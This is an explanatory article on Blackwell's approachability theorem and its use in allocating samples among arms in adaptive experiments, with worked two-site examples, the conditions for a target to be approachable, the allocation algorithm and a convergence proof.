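# Blackwell approachability for choosing sample allocations in adaptive experiments

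## Adaptive experiments as games with several payoffs

Blackwell approachability is a result in game theory about repeated games in which the payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of a single one. The American mathematician and statistician David Blackwell published it in 1956. It establishes when a player can steer the average of those lists into a chosen set, whatever the other player does, and gives a rule for choosing each move. An experimenter who repeatedly divides a limited number of samples among several treatments, sensors or sites is in a similar position. *Towards minimax optimal algorithms for Active Simple Hypothesis Testing* (Vijayan, 2025) proposes a method that uses the theorem to allocate samples in hypothesis tests, and describes the link as apparently new.

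### Arms, budgets and allocations

In an adaptive experiment, the experimenter uses early data to decide how to collect the rest. Each treatment, sensor or source that the experimenter can sample is called an arm. There are K arms, and the experimenter can take T samples in total. An allocation is a vector w of K nonnegative shares that sum to one. For example, w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) assigns 50% of the next samples to the first arm, 30% to the second and 20% to the third.

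Vijayan's method splits the budget into equal batches. Before each batch t, the experimenter looks at the results so far and picks an allocation wₜ, which gives arm k a share wₜ(k) of the batch. If the budget is 1,200 samples in 12 batches, each batch has 100 samples, and the allocation above assigns 50, 30 and 20 of them to the arms. The next batch may be split quite differently. After the last batch, the experimenter must draw a conclusion.

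In a static allocation, the experimenter fixes each arm's share of the samples before the first sample and never changes it. The shares are usually equal. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, report that many experiments still use static allocation, partly because data scientists fear that shifting shares will bias a naive analysis. But adaptive allocation does work at scale. They cite a Netflix experiment on prepaid cards that divided about 125,000 visitors adaptively over two months. In drug regulation, the European Medicines Agency's guideline *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers trials whose planners specify in advance how the design may change after an interim analysis. A fixed rule that computes the next allocation from past data is one such specification.

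### Goals that need more than one number

Suppose first that the experimenter only wants precise estimates of each arm's mean. If the standard deviation of each arm's results is known, the best static choice is the Neyman allocation, which gives each arm samples in proportion to its standard deviation. For example, with 400 patients and two treatments whose standard deviations are 1 and 3, equal groups of 200 give a total squared error of 1/200 + 9/200 = 0.05. Groups of 100 and 300 reduce it to 1/100 + 9/300 = 0.04.

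If the noisier treatment is also the worse one, the statistically best allocation puts three quarters of the patients on the inferior drug. The best allocation for patients would put nobody on it, but the experimenter would then learn nothing about that drug. Lin and colleagues describe this as a conflict between inference and regret, the loss from assigning people to inferior arms. According to *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026), there may be no method that is optimal for both. Li and Shi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, add participants' privacy as a further aim. They proved that in their setting, protecting privacy requires almost no sacrifice in the other aims once the experiment is large, so the lasting conflict is still between participants' welfare and accuracy.

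One option is to combine the aims into a single score, as Lin and colleagues do with a joint objective. This works well if the experimenter can say how many badly treated patients a given gain in precision is worth. Often, though, the goal is to keep each loss within a limit, and a sum can hide a violation. If the limit is 1 for each loss, losses of 0.2 and 1.6 have a smaller sum than losses of 1 and 1, even though only the
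latter pair meets both limits. Other goals, such as keeping two quantities equal, don't involve making either quantity larger or smaller. For these it is simpler to keep the quantities separate.

### Averages, target sets and distance

The vector payoff of a round is the list of numbers that the round produces, one for each quantity the experimenter wants to control. With two quantities it is a dot on a sheet of graph paper. After t rounds there are t dots, and the average payoff f̄ₜ is their centre of gravity. A new dot fₜ₊₁ pulls the average towards itself:

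f̄ₜ₊₁ = f̄ₜ + (fₜ₊₁ − f̄ₜ)/(t + 1).

The tenth round moves the average a tenth of the way to the new dot, and the thousandth round moves it only a thousandth of the way. A single late round can therefore do little to worsen the average or repair a bad start.

The target set S is the region in which the average should end up. If both losses should be at most 1, S is the quarter of the plane below and to the left of the corner (1, 1). A point's projection onto S is the nearest point in S, and the distance from the point to S is the length of the straight line between the two, which is zero for points in S. The projection of (2, 0.5) is (1, 0.5), at distance 1, and the projection of (4, 5) is the corner (1, 1), at distance √(3² + 4²) = 5. A set is closed if it contains its edge, and convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every point outside a closed convex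 set has exactly one nearest point in the set.

A half-space is a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. It can be written as the set of points z with ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ c, where u is perpendicular to the boundary and ⟨u, z⟩ is the sum u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + …. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. The projection of (4, 5) onto the target is (1, 1), and the line through (1, 1) perpendicular to the segment joining these points is 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 7. The whole target quarter-plane lies on one side of this line and (4, 5) lies on the other. The line is a supporting hyperplane of the target because it touches the target without cutting through it. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) calls the side containing the target the supporting half-space.

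Half-spaces are useful because they reduce a question about vectors to one about a single number. A payoff (z₁, z₂) lies in this half-space exactly when 3z₁ + 4z₂ is at most 7.

### The game

The experiment can now take the form of a repeated game between the experimenter and an opposing player, nature. In round t:

1. The experimenter picks an allocation wₜ, using the record of earlier rounds.
2. Nature picks a move vₜ, which may depend on wₜ.
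3. The experimenter observes the vector payoff f(wₜ, vₜ) and updates the average.

"Nature" is only a name for whatever outcomes the experiment produces. In Vijayan's testing problem, for example, vₜ is the list of the arms' observed outcome frequencies in batch t.

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) assumes that each player's possible moves form a closed, bounded, convex set and that the payoff is affine in each move separately. So if nature's move is fixed, an equal blend of two allocations earns the average of their payoffs. The target set S is approachable if the experimenter has a rule for choosing the next allocation from past rounds that makes the distance from f̄ₜ to S go to zero for every sequence v₁, v₂, … that nature may produce. The experimenter must commit to the rule in advance, and the same rule must work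 for every sequence.

In much of the literature, both players move simultaneously and choose at random from a finite list of options, so the average approaches the set only with high probability or with probability one. Vijayan lets nature move second and asks for a deterministic guarantee. That suits sample allocation because an allocation is already a mixture. A share of 0.5 means that half of the batch goes to the arm, so no randomization is needed.

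Treating the data as an opponent gives a guarantee that holds for every sequence of results, even though results from patients and sensors are usually close to random. The guarantee therefore covers unlucky sequences without a model of how likely they are. This matters in a test with a fixed budget because wrong conclusions come from runs in which the data happen to be misleading. Vijayan also takes the worst case over the hypotheses, so the error probability falls at least as fast as guaranteed, whichever hypothesis is true.

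In the talk *On the Game-Theoretic Nature of Optimality in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vijayan notes that worst-case aims can be conservative. An experimenter with a trustworthy model of the data may do better on ordinary runs by using it, and may reach targets that nobody could guarantee against every data sequence.

### Two sites and a diagonal

In our running example, an experimenter collects samples at two sites, including site A. At the start of each round, the experimenter chooses a, the share of that round's samples that goes to site A, between 0 and 1. After the round, the experimenter learns from the records b, the share of the round's cases that belonged to A. The two shares should match, so the payoff is (a, b) and the target set is the diagonal a = b. Abernethy and colleagues use the same game, without the sites, to show how vector payoffs differ from ordinary ones.

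The possible payoffs (a, b) fill a square, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The experimenter chooses a, which fixes a vertical line, and nature then chooses a point on that line. The line meets the diagonal only at (a, a). The projection of (a, b) onto the diagonal is ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2), and the distance from (a, b) to the diagonal is |a − b|/√2.

No choice of a is safe in a single round. If a is at most 1/2, the outcome b = 1 leaves a gap of at least 1/2, and if a is larger, b = 0 does the same. The most cautious choice, a = 1/2, can still miss the diagonal by 0.354. Repeating a = 1/2 does not help, because if every case belongs to A in every round, the average stays at (0.5, 1).

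The average can still reach the target if the experimenter adapts. The experimenter can do this with a simple rule, choosing any a in the first round and then setting a equal to the previous round's b. Here are five rounds that start at a = 0.5, with arbitrary values of b.

| Round | a | b | Gap in this round | Average a | Average b | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
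| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.100 |

Individual rounds remain bad, with a mean gap of 0.5 and no sign of improvement, but the two average shares stay close together. Each b except the latest becomes the next round's a, so these terms cancel in the sum. After t rounds, the averages therefore differ by exactly (a₁ − bₜ)/t, which is at most 1/t in size. After 100 rounds, they are within 0.01 of each other, regardless of the cases.

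The example also shows that a goal for the average is much weaker than a goal for each round. If b alternates between 0 and 1, the copying rule is wrong by the full amount in every round after the first, and a round in which all cases belong to A gets no samples from A. This may not matter if the samples are pooled into a data set that should end up representative, provided the rounds are of equal size. It would matter a great deal if each round's samples had to serve that round's cases.

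Copying works here because the target requires only that the experimenter's number equal nature's. It does not help with the quarter-plane of limits, for example, and in general Blackwell's strategy replaces it.

### Where the minimax theorem stops

For payoffs that are single numbers, a much older result makes all this adapting unnecessary. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may mix their options. If a player can secure at least c in reply to each strategy of the opponent, known in advance, then one fixed strategy secures at least c against all of them. Maurice Sion extended this in 1958 to general convex, compact sets of moves. For a payoff g(w, v) that is affine in each move, as here, Sion's theorem gives

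min over w of max over v of g(w, v) = max over v of min over w of g(w, v).

The experimenter, who wants g to be small, moves first on the left side, and nature moves first on the right. The two sides are equal, so neither player gains from knowing the other's move in advance.

When payoffs are vectors, knowing b beforehand can determine whether the experimenter reaches the target. An experimenter who knew b would set a = b and land on the diagonal each time, but no single a lands there for every b. The diagonal is the intersection of two half-planes, a ≤ b and a ≥ b. Choosing a = 0 guarantees the first and a = 1 guarantees the second, and each is a scalar problem of the kind von Neumann studied, but the same a has to satisfy both conditions. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, describe repeated play as an "elegant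 compromise" between being able to answer a known move and having one move that is good against all.

Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* appeared in the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* in 1956. For closed convex target sets, its results imply that an experimenter who could answer every known move with a payoff in the set can also bring the average payoff to that set without knowing any move in advance.

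## Checking whether a target set can be reached

A target set is approachable if a single rule works against every sequence of results. There are too many rules and sequences to try them all, so Blackwell's theorem replaces the search with a test on single rounds.

### The theorem

The experimenter's allocations w form a closed, bounded, convex set W, such as all the ways of dividing a batch among K arms. Nature's moves v form a set V of the same kind. The payoff f(w, v) is affine in each move separately, so it is bounded. The target set S is nonempty, closed and convex. If both players choose from finite lists, W and V consist of mixed actions (probability distributions over the lists), and f is the expected payoff.

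The test describes S by its half-spaces. For a direction u, the support function

σ_S(u) = sup over z in S of ⟨u, z⟩

measures how far S extends in that direction. For the quarter-plane where both losses are at most 1, σ_S(3, 4) = 7, which is the boundary value found earlier for the half-space 3z₁ + 4z₂ ≤ 7. In the direction (−1, 0) the support function is infinite, because the target puts no lower limit on the first loss. Such directions impose no condition.

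The theorem involves two conditions:

- The half-space condition: for every direction u there is an allocation w such that ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ ≤ σ_S(u) for all v in V.
- The response condition: for every v in V there is an allocation w such that f(w, v) lies in S.

Under the assumptions above, the half-space condition and the response condition are each necessary and sufficient for S to be approachable. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) states this result for the half-space condition, and *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) gives it for the response condition. Other papers, including *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026), call them the primal and dual conditions.

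Under the half-space condition, the experimenter must choose w before seeing v, but the payoff has to satisfy only one linear inequality. The response condition lets the experimenter see v first, but the payoff must satisfy every inequality that defines S.

### Why the two conditions agree

Suppose that the response condition holds, and fix a direction u. For each v, some allocation produces a payoff in S, and every point z of S has ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ σ_S(u). Therefore

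max over v of min over w of ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ ≤ σ_S(u).

The quantity ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ is a single number and is affine in each move, so Sion's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to trade places:

min over w of max over v of ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ ≤ σ_S(u).

The allocation that attains this minimum satisfies the inequality against every v, which is the half-space condition. Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, stresses that this reversal of the order of moves works for half-spaces but not for convex sets in general. In the site example, it fails for the diagonal, which is a convex set.

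This half of the proof uses the convexity of W and V. To see why, suppose that the experimenter must send each batch entirely to one of the two sites, so that a is 0 or 1. Let the payoff be the mismatch a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sample and a randomly chosen case come from different sites. The target is an average mismatch of at most 1/2. If the experimenter knows b, one of the two values of a meets this target. But nature moves second and can put all the cases at the other site in every round, which makes the average mismatch 1. If the experimenter can split a batch, a = 1/2 gives a mismatch of 1/2 whatever b is.

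For the other half of the proof, suppose that the response condition fails at some move v₀. Let F be the set of payoffs f(w, v₀) that the experimenter can get against v₀. F is closed, bounded and convex, because W is and f is affine in w. F and S are disjoint, and S is also closed and convex, so a hyperplane strictly separates them. This gives a direction u with ⟨u, f(w, v₀)⟩ > σ_S(u) for every w. Whichever allocation the experimenter chooses, nature can reply with v₀ and put the payoff outside the half-space ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ σ_S(u), so the half-space condition fails too.

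This step relies on S being convex. If S were a ring and F a single point in its hole, the two sets would not meet, but no straight line could separate them.

### Why the condition is necessary

If the response condition fails at v₀, nature can play v₀ in every round. Because f is affine in w, the average payoff after t rounds is f(w̄ₜ, v₀), where w̄ₜ is the average of the allocations so far. This point is in F, and F lies at some distance δ > 0 from S, so the average payoff is always at least δ away from S. Knowing v₀ from the start would not help the experimenter avoid this.

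A set is excludable if nature can keep the average payoff at a positive distance from it in this way. Perchet notes that every closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable. Proving that the condition is also sufficient requires a strategy. In each round, Blackwell's strategy derives a direction from the current average payoff and plays the allocation that the half-space condition provides for that direction.

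### Running the test

In practice, the response condition is usually the easier one to try first:

1. Write down W, V, f and S, and include in V everything that the data could do.
2. Treat v as known and solve for an allocation that puts f(w, v) in S. If the solution is a valid allocation for every v, the target is approachable.
3. If some v has no answer, the target is out of reach. Find a direction u that separates S from the payoffs available against that v, because it identifies the combination of demands that cannot be met.
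4. If there is no obvious formula for the response, compute min over w of max over v of ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ for individual directions and compare the result with σ_S(u).

For the diagonal a = b in the site example, the response is a = b, which is a valid share for every b between 0 and 1, so the diagonal passes. The half-space condition gives the same answer. The support function of the diagonal line is finite only in the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and their multiples, where it is zero. These directions give the two half-planes discussed earlier, one guaranteed by a = 0 and the other by a = 1.

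Now suppose that site A's cases are especially informative, and the experimenter wants A's share of the samples to be at least twice its share of the cases. The target set is a ≥ 2b. If b = 0.3, any a of at least 0.6 meets the target. If b = 1, a would have to be at least 2, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the test fails. It fails in the direction (−1, 2), where the target is the half-plane −a + 2b ≤ 0 and the support function is zero. Whatever a the experimenter chooses, nature can reply with b = 1, and −a + 2b is then 2 − a, which is at least 1.

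Checking only nature's extreme moves can give the wrong answer. Suppose we use the mismatch payoff again, allow split batches, and require an average mismatch of at most 0.1. The experimenter can avoid any mismatch by answering b = 0 with a = 0 and b = 1 with a = 1. But if b = 1/2, the mismatch is 1/2 for every a, so the target is unreachable.

The other shortcut, checking each demand separately, can miss that a target set is unreachable, because the half-space condition must also hold for all weighted combinations of the demands. Suppose that neither of two arms may receive more than 40% of the samples. The payoff is (a, 1 − a), where a is the first arm's share, and both entries should be at most 0.4. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass, with a = 0 and a = 1 respectively. The direction (1, 1) fails, because the shares always sum to 1 and the target allows a sum of at most 0.8.

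For a single direction, the computation in step 4 is an easy saddle-point problem, as Garber and Massalha explain. If V has finitely many corners, the worst v for a given w and u is at a corner, and the problem becomes a linear program. Finding the worst direction is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Approachability in repeated games*, proved that checking Blackwell's conditions is NP-hard even when the target is a single point, so a method that is fast on all large problems is unlikely. With two or three quantities, an experimenter can still scan a fine grid of directions. In many designed experiments, the experimenter can skip this search and use a response formula to determine whether the target set can be reached.

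### Targets that are not convex

The experimenter could try to fix the oversampling goal by capping it, so that site A should get twice its share of the cases if possible and all of the samples otherwise. The target is then a = min(2b, 1), a bent line that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) and then to (1, 1). The response condition holds because this formula gives an a for every b, but the line is neither convex nor approachable.

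A two-phase example shows this. In the first phase, no cases belong to A, so b = 0 in every round, and a rule that approaches the target must bring the average of a close to 0. Nature then sets b = 1 for a second phase of equal length. The average of b is now 1/2, so the target requires the average of a to be 1. But that average can be at most about 1/2, even if every sample in the second phase goes to A. The average payoff is then at least about 0.22 from the target. This happens even though each response was right for its own phase, because the average of two points on a bent line need not lie on the line.

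The response condition does establish that the target's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the target, is approachable. Here the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (1, 1). Copying the previous b reaches the triangle because the diagonal is one of its edges, but this rule does no oversampling.

Telgarsky gives an example in which nature can control the average payoff. The experimenter and nature each divide one unit between two options, with shares w and v, and the payoff is (w₁v₁, w₂v₂). The target requires one of these products to be zero and the other to be at least about 1/2. An experimenter who knows v can meet the target by putting everything on the option where nature puts more. But the game is symmetric, so nature can use Blackwell's strategy to drive the two average products towards equality, and every point where they are equal is at least 0.35 from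 the target.

For non-convex sets, Blackwell gave a different condition. A closed set S is a B-set if for every point z outside S there are a nearest point π in S and an allocation w such that

⟨f(w, v) − π, z − π⟩ ≤ 0 for all v in V.

In other words, z lies on one side of the hyperplane through π perpendicular to the segment from z to π, and every possible next payoff lies on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. If the current average is z, the next payoff therefore moves it towards π, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds. This is enough for Blackwell's convergence argument, so every B-set is approachable. If S is convex, the hyperplane supports S and the condition reduces to the half-space condition.

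Some non-convex targets satisfy the condition. Suppose the experimenter wants all the samples to come from one site in the long run, but does not mind which. The target is then the two lines a = 0 and a = 1. If the average has a = 0.3, the nearest point is on the line a = 0, and choosing a = 0 satisfies the condition. If the average has a = 0.7, choosing a = 1 satisfies it. At a = 0.5 there are two nearest points, and either can be used.

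The bent line fails the check. Its nearest point to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.3), and the direction from that point to (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, 2). The condition becomes −a + 2b ≤ 0 for all b, which the experimenter could not guarantee even if the target were the half-plane a ≥ 2b.

An approachable set need not be a B-set. If we add the isolated point (0, 1) to the diagonal, the set stays approachable because the experimenter can aim at the diagonal and ignore the extra point. But the B-set condition fails near (0, 1), since nature can always move the average away from there. Spinat showed in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability* (2002) that every approachable closed set contains a B-set, so such a set can fail the condition only because it has extra points outside a B-set. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) also credits the result to Hou (1971).

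Perchet's sketch of the proof starts from a smallest approachable subset of S that is closed and bounded. If this subset were not a B-set, the condition would fail at one of its points, and nature would have a move that pushes the average out of the subset whenever it comes close to that point. A successful rule would then have to keep the average away from the point in the long run. So the experimenter could delete a small neighbourhood of the point and still have an approachable set, contradicting the choice of a smallest one.

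Telgarsky carries out the deletion in successive passes over S, each removing small neighbourhoods of the points where the condition fails. If nothing is left after finitely many passes, S is not approachable. Otherwise, the passes converge to a nonempty set which, under the assumptions used here, is a B-set. On the bent line, the slanted part is removed first. The remaining segment on a = 1 then has an exposed endpoint at b = 1/2, from which nature can pull the average away by playing b = 0, and later passes remove the segment progressively from that end.

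*Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games* (As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin, 2009) uses control theory to derive a similar test. It proves that a set is a B-set exactly when a player can keep the state of a related continuous-time game inside it. Numerical methods can compute the largest such set inside a given S, and S is approachable exactly when that set is not empty. Experimenters will often find it more practical to construct a B-set directly, as Vijayan does for hypothesis testing.

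A non-convex set may be neither approachable nor excludable, because nature may be able to push the average out of the set repeatedly without keeping it out. Vieille proved in *Weak Approachability* (1992) that every set is either approachable or excludable under weaker definitions, which let a player's strategy depend on the number of rounds. These definitions suit experiments with a fixed budget, where the experimenter knows the last round in advance. The bent line is still not approachable under them, because at the halfway point nature can either continue with b = 0 or switch to b = 1, and the experimenter cannot have prepared for both.

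### What to do with an unreachable target

If a convex target fails the test, the experimenter can enlarge it. Let S^α be the set of all points within distance α of S. By the response condition, the smallest α for which S^α is approachable is

α* = max over v of min over w of d(f(w, v), S),

where d is the distance. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, use this formula as their starting point. The half-space condition leads to the same number. The distance from a point x to S is the maximum of ⟨u, x⟩ − σ_S(u) over all u of length at most 1. If we substitute this and apply the minimax theorem twice, we get

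α* = max over such u of [min over w of max over v of ⟨u, f(w, v)⟩ − σ_S(u)].

So the necessary enlargement, α*, equals the worst violation of the half-space condition. For the goal a ≥ 2b, the violation is 1 in the direction (−1, 2), which has length √5. Dividing by that length gives α* = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, and the enlarged target is a ≥ 2b − 1. For the mismatch limit of 0.1, α* is 0.4, which raises the limit to 0.5.

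Enlarging a set equally in all directions makes sense only if the quantities have comparable units. If one loss counts patients and the other is a squared error, the experimenter should rescale them first or relax just one limit. The experimenter can also weaken the goal. The goal a ≥ cb is approachable exactly when c ≤ 1, so the experimenter can guarantee matching site A's share but not exceeding it by any fixed factor. Finally, the experimenter may be able to restrict nature's choices. If A can never have more than half of a round's cases, then b ≤ 1/2 and a ≥ 2b becomes approachable, but the guarantee depends on that limit holding.

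Perchet proved that Blackwell's strategy, aimed at an unreachable convex S, still brings the average to within α* of S in the long run, even if the experimenter doesn't know α*. From a point outside S^α*, the nearest point of S^α* lies on the segment to the nearest point of S, so both targets give the same direction u and the strategy picks the same allocation. But a run that ends close to S does not show that S was approachable. As Mannor and colleagues point out, the strategy handles the sequence that occurred and does not certify that S could be reached under others.

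### The best enlargement in hindsight

The enlargement α* guards against nature's worst move, and most experiments turn out to be easier than that. Once the data are in, the experimenter knows nature's average move v̄ and can compute

φ*(v̄) = min over w of d(f(w, v̄), S),

the smallest enlargement that a fixed allocation could have reached against this average. It is never larger than α* and is often much smaller. It would be ideal to have a rule that always ends within φ*(v̄) of S, up to a vanishing error. Mannor and colleagues proved that in general no such rule exists.

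One of their examples has two options, which we can treat as two arms, and two losses. The aim is to keep the larger of the two average losses as small as possible. Nature can mix two conditions:

| Condition | Losses from arm 1 | Losses from arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Y | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |

If condition X holds throughout, the best fixed allocation puts everything on arm 1, and the larger average loss is 4. If X and Y each hold half of the time, arm 2 has average losses of (2.5, 2.5), so the best result in hindsight is 2.5. Suppose nature chooses X for a long run and then Y for an equally long one. During the first run, the experimenter must put almost everything on arm 1 to stay near 4, so the losses average about (3, 4). By the end of the second run, the hindsight benchmark has fallen to 2.5, but the first loss averages about 3.5 or more over both runs, whatever the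 experimenter does after the switch. As with the bent line, the benchmark can change faster than the average payoff can follow.

Replacing φ* with the smallest concave function that lies above it gives a weaker benchmark that is always achievable. In this example that function equals 4 everywhere, which is easy to meet because an experimenter who always uses arm 1 already keeps the larger of the two losses between 3.5 and 4, depending on the mix.

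Mannor and colleagues therefore propose benchmarks built from a response function Ψ, which assigns an allocation to each possible average move of nature. Suppose the experiment is split into phases with average moves v₁, v₂, …, and each phase uses the allocation Ψ(vᵢ). The benchmark φ_Ψ(v̄) is the largest distance from S to the resulting average payoff, over all ways of splitting v̄ into phases. They prove that every such benchmark is achievable and give an efficient method that works in blocks of growing length. If Ψ always returns arm 1, the benchmark in the example is the 3.5 to 4 just described. If Ψ returns the best allocation for each phase and S is convex, the benchmark is never worse than the concave one, and in some games it is strictly better.

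The method's error shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for Blackwell's strategy with a known approachable target. After 10,000 rounds these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. Mannor and colleagues showed that their block-based type of guarantee cannot have a faster rate, and they left open which response function gives the best benchmark.

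## Computing each round's allocation, and why it works

Blackwell's strategy works for any target set that satisfies the half-space condition. It computes the next allocation from the average payoff so far, without forecasting what nature will do.

### The six steps

The experimenter may choose any allocation in the first round. Before each later round, let t be the number of rounds so far:

1. Compute the average payoff f̄ₜ.
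2. Find its projection πₜ onto the target set S. If f̄ₜ is already in S, choose any allocation and go to step 5.
3. Take the difference uₜ = f̄ₜ − πₜ as the direction.
4. Find an allocation w such that ⟨uₜ, f(w, v)⟩ ≤ ⟨uₜ, πₜ⟩ for every v in V.
5. Divide the next round's samples according to this allocation.
6. Observe the payoff fₜ₊₁ and update the average.

In step 4, ⟨uₜ, πₜ⟩ equals σ_S(uₜ), so the half-space condition guarantees that a suitable allocation exists. The experimenter can find it by solving the scalar game for the direction uₜ. If V has corners v¹, …, vᴶ, the linear program is

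minimise c subject to ⟨uₜ, f(w, vʲ)⟩ ≤ c for every j, w(k) ≥ 0 for every arm k, and w(1) + … + w(K) = 1.

The exact minimum is unnecessary. Any allocation with c ≤ ⟨uₜ, πₜ⟩ will do.

As Perchet points out, the experimenter needs to see only the payoffs, not nature's moves. The strategy also doesn't use the total number of rounds, so its guarantee still holds if the experiment stops early.

### Five rounds at two sites

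In the site example, suppose the average of b, site A's share of the cases, exceeds the average of a, its share of the samples. The direction is then a multiple of (−1, 1), and only a = 1 meets the half-space condition. If A has had more than its share of the samples, only a = 0 does. So the strategy sends the whole round to whichever site has had less than its share of the samples. If the two averages are equal, the average point is on the diagonal and any a is allowed.

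Here is a run in which the experimenter starts with a = 0 and chooses a = 0 again when the choice is free.

| Round | a | b | Average payoff | Projection | Distance | Next a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) | 0 | any |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.625, 0.625) | 0.177 | 1 |
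| 5 | 1 | 0 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | any |

Four of the five rounds miss the diagonal by the full amount, yet the average ends on it. The distance rises in round 4 because the experimenter's free choice turns out badly, but by then one round can't move the average far.

The copying rule would have given the same five values of a here. The two rules differ when b is a fraction. For example, after a first round with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, copying sets a = 0.9 and Blackwell's strategy sets a = 1. Copying gives less extreme allocations, but it only works for targets like this one.

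### The proof

Let dₜ be the distance from f̄ₜ to S, and let ‖x‖ be the length of a vector x. Since πₜ is a point of S, the new average is at least as close to S as it is to πₜ:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̄ₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖.

The new average combines t old payoffs with one new one, so

(t + 1)(f̄ₜ₊₁ − πₜ) = t(f̄ₜ − πₜ) + (fₜ₊₁ − πₜ).

Taking squared lengths on both sides and using the first inequality gives

(t + 1)²dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²dₜ² + 2t⟨f̄ₜ − πₜ, fₜ₊₁ − πₜ⟩ + ‖fₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖².

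The middle term is the cross term. Its first factor, f̄ₜ − πₜ, is the direction uₜ, and step 4 chose the allocation so that ⟨uₜ, fₜ₊₁ − πₜ⟩ ≤ 0 whatever nature does. If the average is already in S, then uₜ = 0 and the cross term vanishes. Either way we can drop it. If M is a number that neither ‖fₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖ nor the first distance d₁ can exceed, what remains is

(t + 1)²dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²dₜ² + M².

So the quantity t²dₜ² starts at no more than M² and grows by at most M² per round. After T rounds, T²d_T² ≤ TM², and therefore

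d_T ≤ M/√T.

Only the cross term could have prevented this. It has a factor of t, so if it could be positive in every round, t²dₜ² could grow as fast as t² and the distance might never shrink. If it is never positive, the worst case is a payoff at right angles to the direction in every round. Squared lengths then add up as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the total deviation over T rounds grows like √T and the average deviation shrinks like 1/√T.

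The proof uses the convexity of S only to ensure that step 4 has a solution, so it also covers nonconvex B-sets if πₜ is a nearest point at which the B-set condition holds.

### What M is

M can be the diameter of the payoff set, the largest distance between two possible payoffs. To see this, write fₜ₊₁ − f̄ₜ as the difference between fₜ₊₁ − πₜ and f̄ₜ − πₜ. Then

‖fₜ₊₁ − f̄ₜ‖² = ‖fₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖² + dₜ² − 2⟨f̄ₜ − πₜ, fₜ₊₁ − πₜ⟩.

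The inner product is at most zero, so the new payoff is no further from πₜ than from the old average, and its distance from the old average is at most the diameter. The first distance d₁ is also at most the diameter, because the response condition puts at least one possible payoff in S.

Lee and colleagues use the same identity but state the bound as 2L/√T, where L is the greatest length of any payoff. Two vectors of length at most L are at most 2L apart, so the diameter never gives a worse bound. It can give a better one because L depends on where the origin is. In the site example, L is √2, so 2L is 2.83, while the diameter of the square is 1.41. Moving the origin to the centre of the square reduces L to 0.707, and the two bounds then agree. If the target is the origin, Lee and colleagues obtain L/√T. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global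 costs* (2020) analyses the same strategy differently and obtains 2√2 times the payoff bound, divided by √T. The larger constant comes from a looser proof, so it doesn't mean the method is slower.

For the two sites, the diameter bound is 0.41 after 12 rounds, 0.14 after 100 and 0.014 after 10,000. The bound also depends on the payoffs' units. If one payoff ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, M is about 100, and the bound takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 1, the whole range of the second payoff. This is another reason to rescale the payoffs first.

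### Whether a faster rate is possible

In general, no strategy can guarantee convergence faster than order 1/√T. Suppose that exactly one of two arms has a loss of 1 in each round, and the experimenter wants an average loss no higher than that of either arm. This target is approachable because an experimenter who knew the losses in advance could choose the better arm. If a fair coin decides which arm has the loss, every allocation has an expected loss of 1/2, but the arm with fewer losses over T rounds has an expected average loss of about 1/2 − 0.4/√T. Every strategy therefore exceeds the target by about 0.4/√T on average, and for some sequence of losses it must exceed the target by at least that much. The payoff set here has diameter 2, so Blackwell's strategy guarantees an excess of at most 2/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the lower bound for any strategy is about 0.004, and Blackwell's guarantee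 is 0.02.

The constant can still be improved. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) defines the best possible constant in front of √T for each problem, where the deviation is totaled over rounds instead of averaged.

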